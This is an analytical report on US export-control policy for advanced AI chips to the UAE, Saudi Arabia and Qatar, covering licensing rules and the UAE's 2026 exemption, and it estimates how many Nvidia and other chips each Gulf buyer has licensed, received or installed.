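The rule was partly a response to Chinese companies renting chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's discussion of it, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia was adding about 3 GW of data-centre capacity within a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

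On 13 May 2025, the day Trump spoke in Riyadh and promised the Gulf more chips, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This removed the cap on the Gulf states, but they still needed licences because BIS kept enforcing the older requirement for the three country groups. With no published cap, each government could negotiate with Washington over the number of chips.

### The UAE framework and the first licences

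The UAE negotiated first. Patel and colleagues reported that its May 2025 deal guaranteed imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them and American companies the rest. A gigawatt can power roughly half a million GPUs of the generation priced in the previous section, so five years of imports at that rate would fill Abu Dhabi's planned 5 GW campus. The import figure was at most an announced one, and it comes from reporting rather than a published agreement.

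In return, the UAE promised to help fund American data centres as powerful as those it was building at home. Whether it is keeping that promise is hard to check without the agreement's terms. Core42, G42's cloud division, is expanding a site in New York to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, and Patel and colleagues also list a 10 MW site in Texas. Those 90 MW are less than half of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Counting Emirati investments in American data-centre companies would bring the total much closer to a match, but buying an existing building adds no capacity.

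The first large licences came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. This was a ceiling, and actual deliveries may be lower. For G42, it was about a third of its reported yearly share. At the prices in the previous section, 35,000 chips with their servers and networking would cost about $1.9 billion. Either company's backers could easily afford that, so export permission limited purchases more than money did at that point.

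A GB300 also does well over twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. The compute from each company's 35,000 chips therefore exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for its whole country. Announced plans were still far larger. Amazon's plan for up to 150,000 GPUs in Riyadh, announced the same month, was more than four times HUMAIN's limit of 35,000.

Buyers also had to distance themselves from Chinese suppliers. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stake in ByteDance in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. G42 did both more than a year before it got the licence.

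### The UAE's exemption of July 2026

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for the UAE's most important buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the country from the missile group to group A:5, alongside NATO members, South Korea and India. The UAE is the only country in that group that belongs to none of the multilateral export-control regimes (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters, 2026). Saudi Arabia is not in the group, so HUMAIN still needs licences.

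*US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says the rule widens access to licence exceptions but leaves the licensing system in place. It disputes press coverage that described the change as making advanced technology licence-free for the UAE. For AI chips, whether a licence is needed depends on who receives them.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Expiry |
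|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | None stated |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | None stated |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

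The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Its text says it is consistent with the May 2025 framework but doesn't mention 500,000 chips a year or G42's one-fifth share. For the approved buyers, money, electricity and Nvidia's output now matter more than export permission, at least until April.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally takes part in licence reviews, has no named role.

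The exemption also changes how Washington can impose safeguards, because licence conditions don't apply to shipments that need no licence. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, denies that this weakens security. He cites an assurance agreement between the two governments and physical and access controls at the company's sites (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). If he is right, the safeguards now depend mainly on that agreement, and outsiders can't check whether the UAE is complying.

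The rule's introduction states that G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but it doesn't define a US company. The binding note doesn't mention nationality. Under that note, the authorisation expires on the same date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so becoming US companies may not be enough without a further decision by BIS.

Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause. It might require G42 only to incorporate in an American state, or it might require selling a majority of the company to American investors. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to sell a majority, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, and Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in September. June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption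 without restructuring G42.

A sale would damage part of G42's business. The company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing that they control as if they owned the equipment. G42 would find it hard to offer that control under American ownership, because American law lets police with a warrant obtain data that an American company holds anywhere in the world.

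### Renting chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. BIS earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the customer receives no hardware or software. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

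The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this route on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other arms-embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 700 watts each, and with Epoch AI's allowance for the equipment around them, these chips draw about 1 MW of IT power, or 0.5% of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW.

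BIS combines data centres that share work when it applies the threshold, so spreading the chips over several buildings doesn't avoid it. Using a middleman doesn't avoid it either, because a customer from a third country also counts if it is training a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a data centre won't disclose enough about its checks on customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

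The rental rule also covers chips installed before it took effect. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The UAE's exemption does not exempt operators there from the rental rule, because the July rule left BIS's separate restrictions on particular uses and users in force, including this one. It therefore applies to both G42 and Microsoft's halls in Abu Dhabi. Gulf operators can no longer count on Chinese tenants to fill empty halls.

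BIS also threatens import restrictions or a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE has more to lose from this than it did a year ago because it has just gained one of the best export statuses BIS offers.

A legal challenge could overturn all or part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether the 2018 act lets BIS regulate computing services that foreign companies provide, and notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. BIS now argues that its 2023 rules already covered some of these rentals, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

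### Will the chips reach China?

Critics fear that someone could move the chips out of the Gulf, or that a Chinese company could use them remotely. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the first concern in May 2025, saying that an inspector need only visit the data centre and count the racks. His point is fair for large, fixed installations, because a rack of 72 GPUs is hard to remove unnoticed if somebody checks regularly, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. But neither government publishes inspection results, so the absence of a public scandal is weak evidence that nothing has gone missing.

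Remote use is harder to detect because the chips stay where they should be. Patel and colleagues, who think the danger of diversion is overstated, concede that customer checks can fail. They cite TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which made most of the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips after orders came through another company. If a manufacturer that large could misjudge its customer, a cloud operator with many tenants could too.

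Public evidence of diversion points more to Southeast Asia than to the Gulf. The November rule names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher risk of diversion. But the absence of Gulf states from that list doesn't show that their risk is low, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia already had licence requirements. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading opponent of the UAE exemption, cited "reported concerns" about diversion rather than a proven case.

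US-approved chip sales to China also complicate the argument. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that the bureau then approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese customers, based on licensing data released by a congressional committee. That is more than twelve times the 70,000 chips licensed for G42 and HUMAIN together in November 2025. The Chinese licences covered older models, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200s to China. Even so, a leak from the Gulf would have to be very large to match the number of chips the US government approved for direct sale. The stronger worry is about quality, because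 China can't legally buy the Gulf's newest chips.

### Does the Gulf take capacity from the United States?

Another objection is that advanced computing capacity should stay in the United States, where the government can protect it and American developers can use it. Patel and colleagues answer that most of the UAE's chips would go to American companies, and that the Gulf has spare electricity while American grids are short of it.

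How chip exports to the Gulf affect the computing power available to American companies depends on whether electricity or chips are scarce. If the companies have chips they can't power, a data centre in Abu Dhabi adds to the compute they can use. If Nvidia can't make enough chips, each one sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for a data centre in Texas. Both shortages can exist at once, and neither the reported framework nor the July rule requires anyone to show that an exported chip had no American buyer.

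The reported four-fifths share for American companies matters a great deal to this argument, but the July rule doesn't guarantee it. Until April, G42 may import as many chips as it can buy. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have restrained the American companies too, but it never took effect. The amounts licensed so far are small compared with the world's stock of chips, so this objection is more about the policy's future effects than its current ones.

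Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the UAE's help against Iran doesn't prove it can keep a data centre secure. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit into a few terabytes, so a thief could copy a product worth billions without moving any chips. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights. BIS formally repealed that control in November 2026, which leaves the companies that run the models with more of the responsibility for protecting those weights in the Gulf.

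### Use by the governments themselves

The July rule is least restrictive for UAE government agencies, the buyers that most worry critics of Gulf rule. These agencies, including the armed forces, may import advanced chips without a licence, and this permission has no expiry date. When BIS assesses companies that want other sensitive goods under the same scheme, it considers American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance, but lists no test for surveillance or political repression.

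The rule excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors from the agencies' blanket approval, but this separation is weak in practice because Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser. American cloud companies could refuse to host some kinds of work in their own data centers, but they can't restrict how an agency uses its own chips. Supporters of the exports mostly respond to other objections, not this one.

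Democrats in Congress also object to the financial ties between the two governments' leaders. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. MGX later used the company's dollar-linked token for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives.

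None of this shows that the US granted the exemption in return for the investment. Emirati lobbying for chips began under Biden, and the war with Iran is a plausible reason for the timing. It is less clear why MGX received its own promise, since the rule gives no specific reason.

### Would a refusal have helped China?

Events since 2023 give little support to the warning, made by supporters of the deals, that the Gulf states will buy Chinese chips and tie themselves to Chinese technology if Washington refuses to sell. During the years when US sales were nearly prohibited, G42 removed its Huawei equipment in the hope of getting American chips. Patel and colleagues, who favour the deals, wrote in May 2025 that Huawei did not have the capacity to sell its AI chips outside China. A refusal at that time would mainly have left the Gulf with fewer chips.

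The argument is stronger as a forecast. A data centre's software, staff and customers adapt to its chips, so a buyer who starts with Nvidia is likely to stay. If Huawei gains enough capacity to export, Gulf companies will already have spent billions on a rival system. The value of this head start depends on when Huawei could deliver in quantity. If that date is far off, Washington would have lost less by delaying export approval for a few years.

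There is firmer evidence that conditions give Washington leverage. G42 cut its Chinese ties, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and G42 is now discussing a sale to American investors. But Washington has used this leverage for several aims at once. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's part in the war with Iran as a reason for the July rule. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-control lawyer, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders don't know how the various agreements are linked. When Washington uses its leverage to obtain investment or military support, it has less left to demand security at data centres.

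The UAE has leverage of its own. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and would lose money if its chip supply stopped, and Emirati funds have backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. With the exemption in place, US officials no longer have occasion to argue over each licence, a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld.

Saudi Arabia remains under the older system, as does Qatar, for which the US approved 300,000 chips in November 2026. BIS can still set terms for each approval in those two countries. With G42, its only opportunity to do so is 6 April 2027, and if the company expects trouble then, it has a strong reason to import as many chips as it can beforehand.

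## What the UAE has bought and installed

In November 2025, Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100) running in the UAE. This is the most reliable public count of AI chips operating in the country. Larger published figures are for chips that have been announced or licensed, not necessarily installed. Chips for the UAE's own flagship project began to arrive in May 2026, but neither G42 nor the government has published how many.

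### The Cerebras machines in America

G42's first large purchase, a 2023 deal with Cerebras for a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy, put no chips in the UAE. The companies built the first supercomputer, designed to have 64 Cerebras systems, in Santa Clara, California, and Cerebras operates it under American law. G42 could therefore use it without an export licence.

Each of the 64 systems contains one chip the size of a dinner plate, cut from a whole silicon wafer. Each chip does the work of many GPUs, so adding 64 to a count of Nvidia chips would be meaningless.

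It is unclear whether any Cerebras or AMD systems have since reached the UAE. In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg that the first American chips would arrive within two months and would come mainly from Nvidia, Cerebras and AMD, according to the Italian newspaper Il Denaro. Reports of the shipment that followed in May mention only Nvidia's chips.

### Microsoft's chips

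Microsoft brought in its first AI chips under licences from the Biden administration. According to Microsoft, these are a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s, together equivalent to 21,500 A100s. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

These figures measure computing power, and the number of physical chips is smaller. An H100's total processing performance is about 3.2 times an A100's, so the first group could contain from about 6,800 chips, if nearly all were H100s and H200s, to just under 21,500, if nearly all were A100s. A GB300 does about eight times as many 8-bit operations a second as an A100, and its total processing performance, which counts its faster 4-bit mode, is about twelve times as high. The second group's 60,400 A100-equivalents therefore come to about 5,000 to 7,500 GB300s, depending on which measure Microsoft used.

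These distinctions are missing from two widely read accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had accumulated more than 21,000 of Nvidia's GPUs, which counts equivalents as actual chips and could overstate the number threefold. The Abu Dhabi Media Office described export licences for "over 80,000 A100-class chips". That figure seems to be the sum of 21,500 and 60,400, so it mixes chips in use with chips that had not yet shipped. The office also listed only A100s, H100s and H200s, although most of the total is GB300s.

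Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters at the time that the newly licensed chips had not shipped but would "in a matter of months", according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* (2025). He said Microsoft would put them in its own data centres. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed their arrival, so they are still best described as licensed rather than installed.

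Microsoft's spending in the UAE is a poor guide to how many chips it has there. The company expected to have spent more than $4.6 billion on data centres and their equipment in the country by the end of 2025. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, 6,800 H100s would cost about $230 million, or 5% of that sum. Servers and networking would add to the cost, but most of the money must have gone on buildings and ordinary cloud equipment.

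Microsoft and G42 announced a 200 MW expansion in November 2025 that is separate from Stargate UAE. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, is building it, and the partners expected the first part to come online before the end of 2026, according to Zawya. The two projects are easy to confuse because Stargate UAE's first phase is also 200 MW, involves G42 and has the same target year. None of the $15.2 billion that Microsoft plans to invest in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 goes to Stargate UAE.

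Microsoft's licensed GB300s would use a small part of its new capacity. 7,500 of them would draw about 17 MW at the 2.3 kilowatts per chip implied by HUMAIN's order for the same generation. The rest could power ordinary cloud servers or chips that Microsoft has bought under the July 2026 exemption.

### G42's licence and the first shipment

G42 had to wait longer than Microsoft. In October 2025 the US government issued Nvidia's first export licences under the May framework, but they covered only chips that American companies would operate in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Microsoft's September licence may be one of these, so adding the September and October licences together could count the same chips twice.

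Tom's Hardware valued the licensed chips at tens of billions of dollars and put 500,000 GPUs in its headline. That valuation is much closer to the cost of a full year's quota under the framework, about $28 billion at The Next Platform's rack prices, than to the cost of the chips in a first batch of licences. At the same prices, Microsoft's 60,400 A100-equivalents would cost less than half a billion dollars.

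G42 received its own permission in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Because the limit is in equivalents, G42 could presumably have used part of it for AMD or Cerebras chips.

The first delivery took about six months. On 8 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that a first batch had arrived and that others would follow (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). That was about two months later than Xiao had predicted. The war with Iran disrupted supply chains and may have caused the delay, but G42 hasn't given a reason.

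Microsoft was already running Nvidia H100s and H200s in the UAE, so this shipment of advanced Nvidia chips can only have been the first under the new partnership. Al Otaiba didn't name the buyer. According to *Al Otaiba*, Ata's report for Gulf News, he linked the delivery to the export approval of November 2025 and to the Abu Dhabi campus, which points to G42. UAE Preferred's *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips* also links the shipment to G42 and Stargate UAE. But Essaid (2026), in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, places it in a wider programme that includes purchases by another Emirati company, Aleria, so some of the chips could have been Aleria's.

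If the whole batch went to G42 under its November licence, the batch contained at most 35,000 GB300-equivalents. Since the July exemption, outsiders have had no licence figure to cap their estimates, and G42 may have imported many more chips or hardly any.

### Aleria

Aleria sells AI infrastructure and software to governments and large companies that want to keep their data under national control. It is an affiliate of International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the conglomerate and G42, so Aleria and G42, two UAE chip buyers that look independent, are both connected to him.

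In March 2026 Aleria completed an agreement with Nvidia for systems built on Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300. Essaid does not say how many chips the agreement covers. In August Aleria announced an expansion in two countries, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). The larger part is in the United States, where Aleria plans to install 8,640 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and later expand to 16,000. The UAE is due to receive 28 racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation.

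Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, so 28 racks would contain about 2,000. Aleria's American order has more than four times as many chips as its Emirati one, though each Vera Rubin GPU is faster. The 16,000 Nvidia chips are all meant for the United States, but a reader could easily credit them to the UAE because the buyer is an Abu Dhabi company.

Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, says the company already has a system running "national workloads" in the UAE, but Aleria hasn't published the system's size. The 28 new racks have only been announced, and they may face an obstacle that G42's chips don't, because Aleria is not among the companies that BIS exempted by name in July. Unless BIS has approved Aleria since, its suppliers need a licence, and neither Aleria nor BIS appears to have announced one.

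### What the 2025 announcement promised

The UAE's largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. Presidents Mohamed bin Zayed and Trump attended its unveiling on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the site would cover 10 square miles and have 5 GW of capacity, and work was already starting on the first 1 GW. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would power the campus. American cloud companies would use it to serve people within 3,200 km of the UAE, nearly half the world's population.

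The announcement reserved the campus's compute for American hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers", but SemiAnalysis reported that G42's fifth of the imported chips was for its own cloud and data centres. Both can be true if G42's cloud division counts as an approved provider, or if G42 installs its share outside the campus. The published text doesn't show which is the case.

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of this campus, and Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion.

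### Who builds, owns, operates and rents Stargate UAE

G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI is also the main customer for the capacity G42 is developing.

Ownership of the chips is harder to establish because the partners haven't published their contracts. G42 may buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI, or Oracle may install its own chips in a hall it leases from G42. Both arrangements are common in the industry. The answer affects any count of Emirati compute, because in the second case the UAE would own a building and earn rent, while an American company would own the computing hardware.

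Some evidence favours the first arrangement, at least for part of the site. Al Otaiba said the US had approved the November exports to support the campus, and G42 was the Emirati company that received the approval. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress about safeguards for clusters in the UAE "used and owned by G42", though he may have meant other G42 sites. Since July, Oracle and OpenAI have been able to import chips into the UAE without a licence, so the later halls could have different owners from the first.

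### How many chips the first 200 MW should hold

G42 hasn't published how many chips Stargate UAE's first phase will have, but its 200 MW of power allows a rough estimate. If all 200 MW goes to IT equipment, it would run about 86,000 GPUs of the GB300's generation or 60,000 Vera Rubins, at the power per chip implied by HUMAIN's order. If the 200 MW also has to cover cooling, and the site is as inefficient as the Gulf average, the figures fall to about 48,000 and 33,000.

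In the more generous case, G42's 35,000 licensed GB300s would draw about 80 MW, or 40% of the hall's capacity. To fill the rest, G42 or its partners would have to bring in more chips, which has been legally simple since July. One year of G42's reported share under the May framework, 100,000 chips, would be more than enough.

### What was running by December 2026

The target date for the first 200 MW has changed. Il Denaro gives the original forecast as the third quarter of 2026. In January Xiao expected to finish earlier and then add between 200 and 500 MW every quarter, which would complete the remaining 800 MW in six months to a year. In May Al Otaiba promised the first phase "very soon". In June Hancock gave the end of the year as the target, and in late October G42 was still giving 2026, with no more specific date.

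As of early December, neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced that the 200 MW is running. Some racks could already be working, since operators often switch on large sites in stages and don't have to announce each one. But G42 has had good reason to announce the milestone, which its chief executive once expected in the spring, so the lack of an announcement suggests that most of the phase is unfinished.

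In September 2026, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was also revising its plan for the other 4 GW because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Work on the first phase would continue, with added protection against air attack. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

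G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned but that it kept the project's "specifics" under continuous review, so it could still move the later phases elsewhere. In late October, EconoTimes still described a single 10-square-mile campus, but it relied on G42's earlier announcement, so its article is weak evidence against a revision. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), published the next day, also treats the 5 GW campus as a plan. The 5 GW should therefore be counted as announced capacity, whatever the final layout.

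### What the UAE uses its compute for

The UAE's best-known language models were trained mostly on chips outside the country. The Technology Innovation Institute rented the A100s for its 40-billion-parameter Falcon model from Amazon's cloud. Jais, an Arabic and English model that a G42 company released in 2023 with Cerebras and Abu Dhabi's AI university, was trained on Condor Galaxy 1 in California. A research team can train and publish models of this size by renting chips abroad, without a sovereign data centre.

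The chips now in the UAE seem to do mostly inference, which means running trained models for users. Microsoft says it uses its GPUs there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, to run its Copilot assistants, and, together with G42, to serve Emirati companies and public bodies. It hasn't published what share of the computing goes to each use.

Microsoft also points to demand, estimating that 59.4% of people in the UAE were using generative AI in late 2025, the highest share in the world. But data centres in Europe or America can serve people there, so high usage doesn't show that the UAE's own chips are in heavy use.

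The government wants to become a large customer, and in April 2026 it set a target of using AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will eventually be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. Aleria already serves government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and the executives in Essaid's report expect such systems to matter more in fields including defence, drones and video surveillance. None of the operators publishes how much of its compute goes to the armed forces or the police.

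The most concrete industrial example is the state oil company, ADNOC, which developed a system called ENERGYai with the Emirati firm AIQ. The system is built around a 70-billion-parameter language model and more than 50 years of company data. On 2 November 2026, ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). ADNOC hopes to cut the time it takes to prepare development plans from months to hours. The UA.News article doesn't give the location of the chips for this work, though Stargate UAE would be an obvious place for some of it.

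The main argument for building on this scale is demand from foreign customers, but there is little evidence of it so far. Xiao has spoken of reaching about four billion people through the UAE's network connections, but that is an estimate of potential users, and G42 named no overseas customer when it announced Stargate UAE. Aleria is the closest to having an export business already. Leandri told The National in May that about 60% of its customers were outside the UAE, and that it was working in the United States, Kazakhstan, Europe, South Africa and Latin America. But Aleria also runs a system in the United States, so the 60% figure doesn't show how much foreign customers use the chips in the UAE.

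### The stock, deal by deal

The rows below overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. G42's licensed chips, the May shipment and the first phase of Stargate UAE may include some of the same hardware, and the yearly quota would cover most of the later purchases. Ranges in brackets are estimates from the calculations above.

| Buyer | Chip type | Number | Stage | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
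| Unnamed Emirati buyer | Nvidia | "Thousands" | Unclear: access secured, perhaps by renting | August 2023 | Financial Times |
| G42 | Cerebras wafer-size chips | 64 in the first system | Running, in California | 2023 | G42 and Cerebras |
| G42 (one-fifth) and US companies (four-fifths) | Nvidia's best current chips | 500,000 a year | Announced | May 2025 | SemiAnalysis |
| Microsoft | A100, H100, H200 | 21,500 A100-equivalents (6,800–21,500 chips) | Running | November 2025 | Microsoft |
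| Microsoft | GB300 | 60,400 A100-equivalents (5,000–7,500 chips) | Licensed; delivery unconfirmed | September 2025 | Microsoft |
| G42 | GB300 or equivalent | Up to 35,000 | Licensed | November 2025 | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Probably G42 | Nvidia, model not stated | Not published | Delivered | May 2026 | The National |
| Aleria | Nvidia, model not stated | Not published | Running | August 2026 | Khaleej Times |
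| Aleria | Vera Rubin | 28 racks (about 2,000 chips) | Announced | August 2026 | Khaleej Times |
| Aleria | Blackwell Ultra | 8,640, later 16,000 | Announced, for the United States | August 2026 | Khaleej Times |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Not published | Not published (room for 33,000–86,000) | Announced; under construction | Due in 2026 | EconoTimes |

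## What Saudi Arabia and Qatar have bought and installed

HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud service had 1.1 MW of equipment in operation at its launch around 1 September 2026 (Ismail 2026, *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*). The service uses Nvidia's B300 chip. HUMAIN's next B300 order implies 2.3 kilowatts per chip, so 1.1 MW would run about 470 chips. Less than ten months earlier, HUMAIN had announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. It also runs an AMD cluster, which is probably much larger, but hasn't published its size. Qatar has no publicly known AI cluster that is comparably ambitious, although in November 2026 the US government agreed to license up to 300,000 chips for the country.

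### HUMAIN's plans, May 2025 to February 2026

NVIDIA (2025) announced the first plan on 13 May 2025, the day after HUMAIN's launch. HUMAIN would build data centres with a capacity of up to 500 MW over five years and install "several hundred thousand" GPUs in them. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s. Aguinaldo, an editor at MEED, described this deal and AMD's as preliminary, and noted that AMD's investment would go to the United States as well as Saudi Arabia.

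The chip count and power capacity in Nvidia's announcement don't quite match. A rack of 72 GPUs from the generation before Vera Rubin draws about 145 kilowatts, so 18,000 chips would fill 250 racks and need about 36 MW. At that rate, 500 MW could power 250,000 chips, the low end of "several hundred thousand", but only about 150,000 Vera Rubins.

In November 2025, HUMAIN raised the figure to as many as 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years. This total covers both Saudi Arabia and the United States, where HUMAIN wants to build data centres with an American company, Global AI. HUMAIN didn't publish how many chips each country would get. It also left unclear whether the 600,000 include the chips it announced the same day for xAI and Amazon in Saudi Arabia.

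By February 2026, Semafor had reported that HUMAIN expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, or 100,000 a year, half the earlier figure of 200,000. HUMAIN may have scaled back its plans, or the 400,000 may be the Saudi share of the earlier total.

### The 18,000 chips of the first phase

HUMAIN has announced the same 18,000 GB300s at least three times, each time for a different purpose, so adding up the announcements would count the same chips more than once. In May 2025 it said they were for training and running Saudi Arabia's own models. In November it named xAI as its partner in launching them, as part of a plan to train future versions of Grok. In 2026 it presented the same supercomputer as the basis for developing self-driving taxis, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN, NVIDIA bring Robotaxi-ready platform to Middle East*.

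One machine can serve several users, but they would have to divide its time. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 18,000 GB200-generation chips for more than six months, based on Epoch AI's figures.

HUMAIN described this first phase in 2026 as "already underway", which could mean anything from preparing the site to testing racks. It does not appear to have announced that the supercomputer is running. At about 36 MW, the machine would be more than thirty times the size of the Nvidia cloud that HUMAIN publicised in September, so the company would have had good reason to announce it if it were running. The cloud isn't part of the supercomputer, since it uses HGX B300 servers and the supercomputer would use GB300s, which combine the same generation of GPU with Nvidia's Grace processors.

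### The licence and the first shipment

HUMAIN's export licence of November 2025 covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That was almost twice the planned first phase, but 6% of the 600,000 chips HUMAIN announced the same day. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) estimated the value of the approvals for HUMAIN and G42 at $1 billion. That would be about $14,000 each for the 70,000 chips approved, less than half the H100's launch price, so the estimate is probably too low.

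HUMAIN got its first chips sooner than G42, whose first known shipment came about six months after its licence. In December 2025 Tareq Amin announced on LinkedIn that HUMAIN had received its first shipment of Nvidia's latest AI chips, according to the Arabic-language outlet Amwal. He said his team would have everything running before the new year, but did not say how many chips had arrived.

Some Saudi computing capacity may have been running early in 2026. Luma AI, a Californian company whose model generates video, told Semafor in February that it would start using capacity in the kingdom within weeks. Its chief executive said the export approvals had removed the biggest uncertainty about moving work there. But HUMAIN had led a $900 million investment round in Luma, so Luma's plans are weak evidence that companies without Saudi funding want to use Saudi computing capacity.

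### What HUMAIN had running by September 2026

In August 2025 HUMAIN began building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam. Amin expected both to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). A year later, HUMAIN gave its next detailed account of what was running at LEAP, a technology conference near Riyadh.

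HUMAIN published a size only for its Nvidia cloud, which has 470 chips. It said customers were using more than 90% of the cluster. One of them is the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. A handful of customers can keep 470 chips busy, so high utilisation is weak evidence that HUMAIN could find customers for hundreds of megawatts. Middle East AI News took it as confirmation that demand exceeds supply, which may be true at the cluster's current size.

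KAUST's university supercomputer, Shaheen III, has 2,800 Grace Hopper chips and is the larger Nvidia machine. A B300 does well over twice as many 8-bit operations a second as one of Shaheen III's H100-generation GPUs, but Shaheen III has about six times as many chips.

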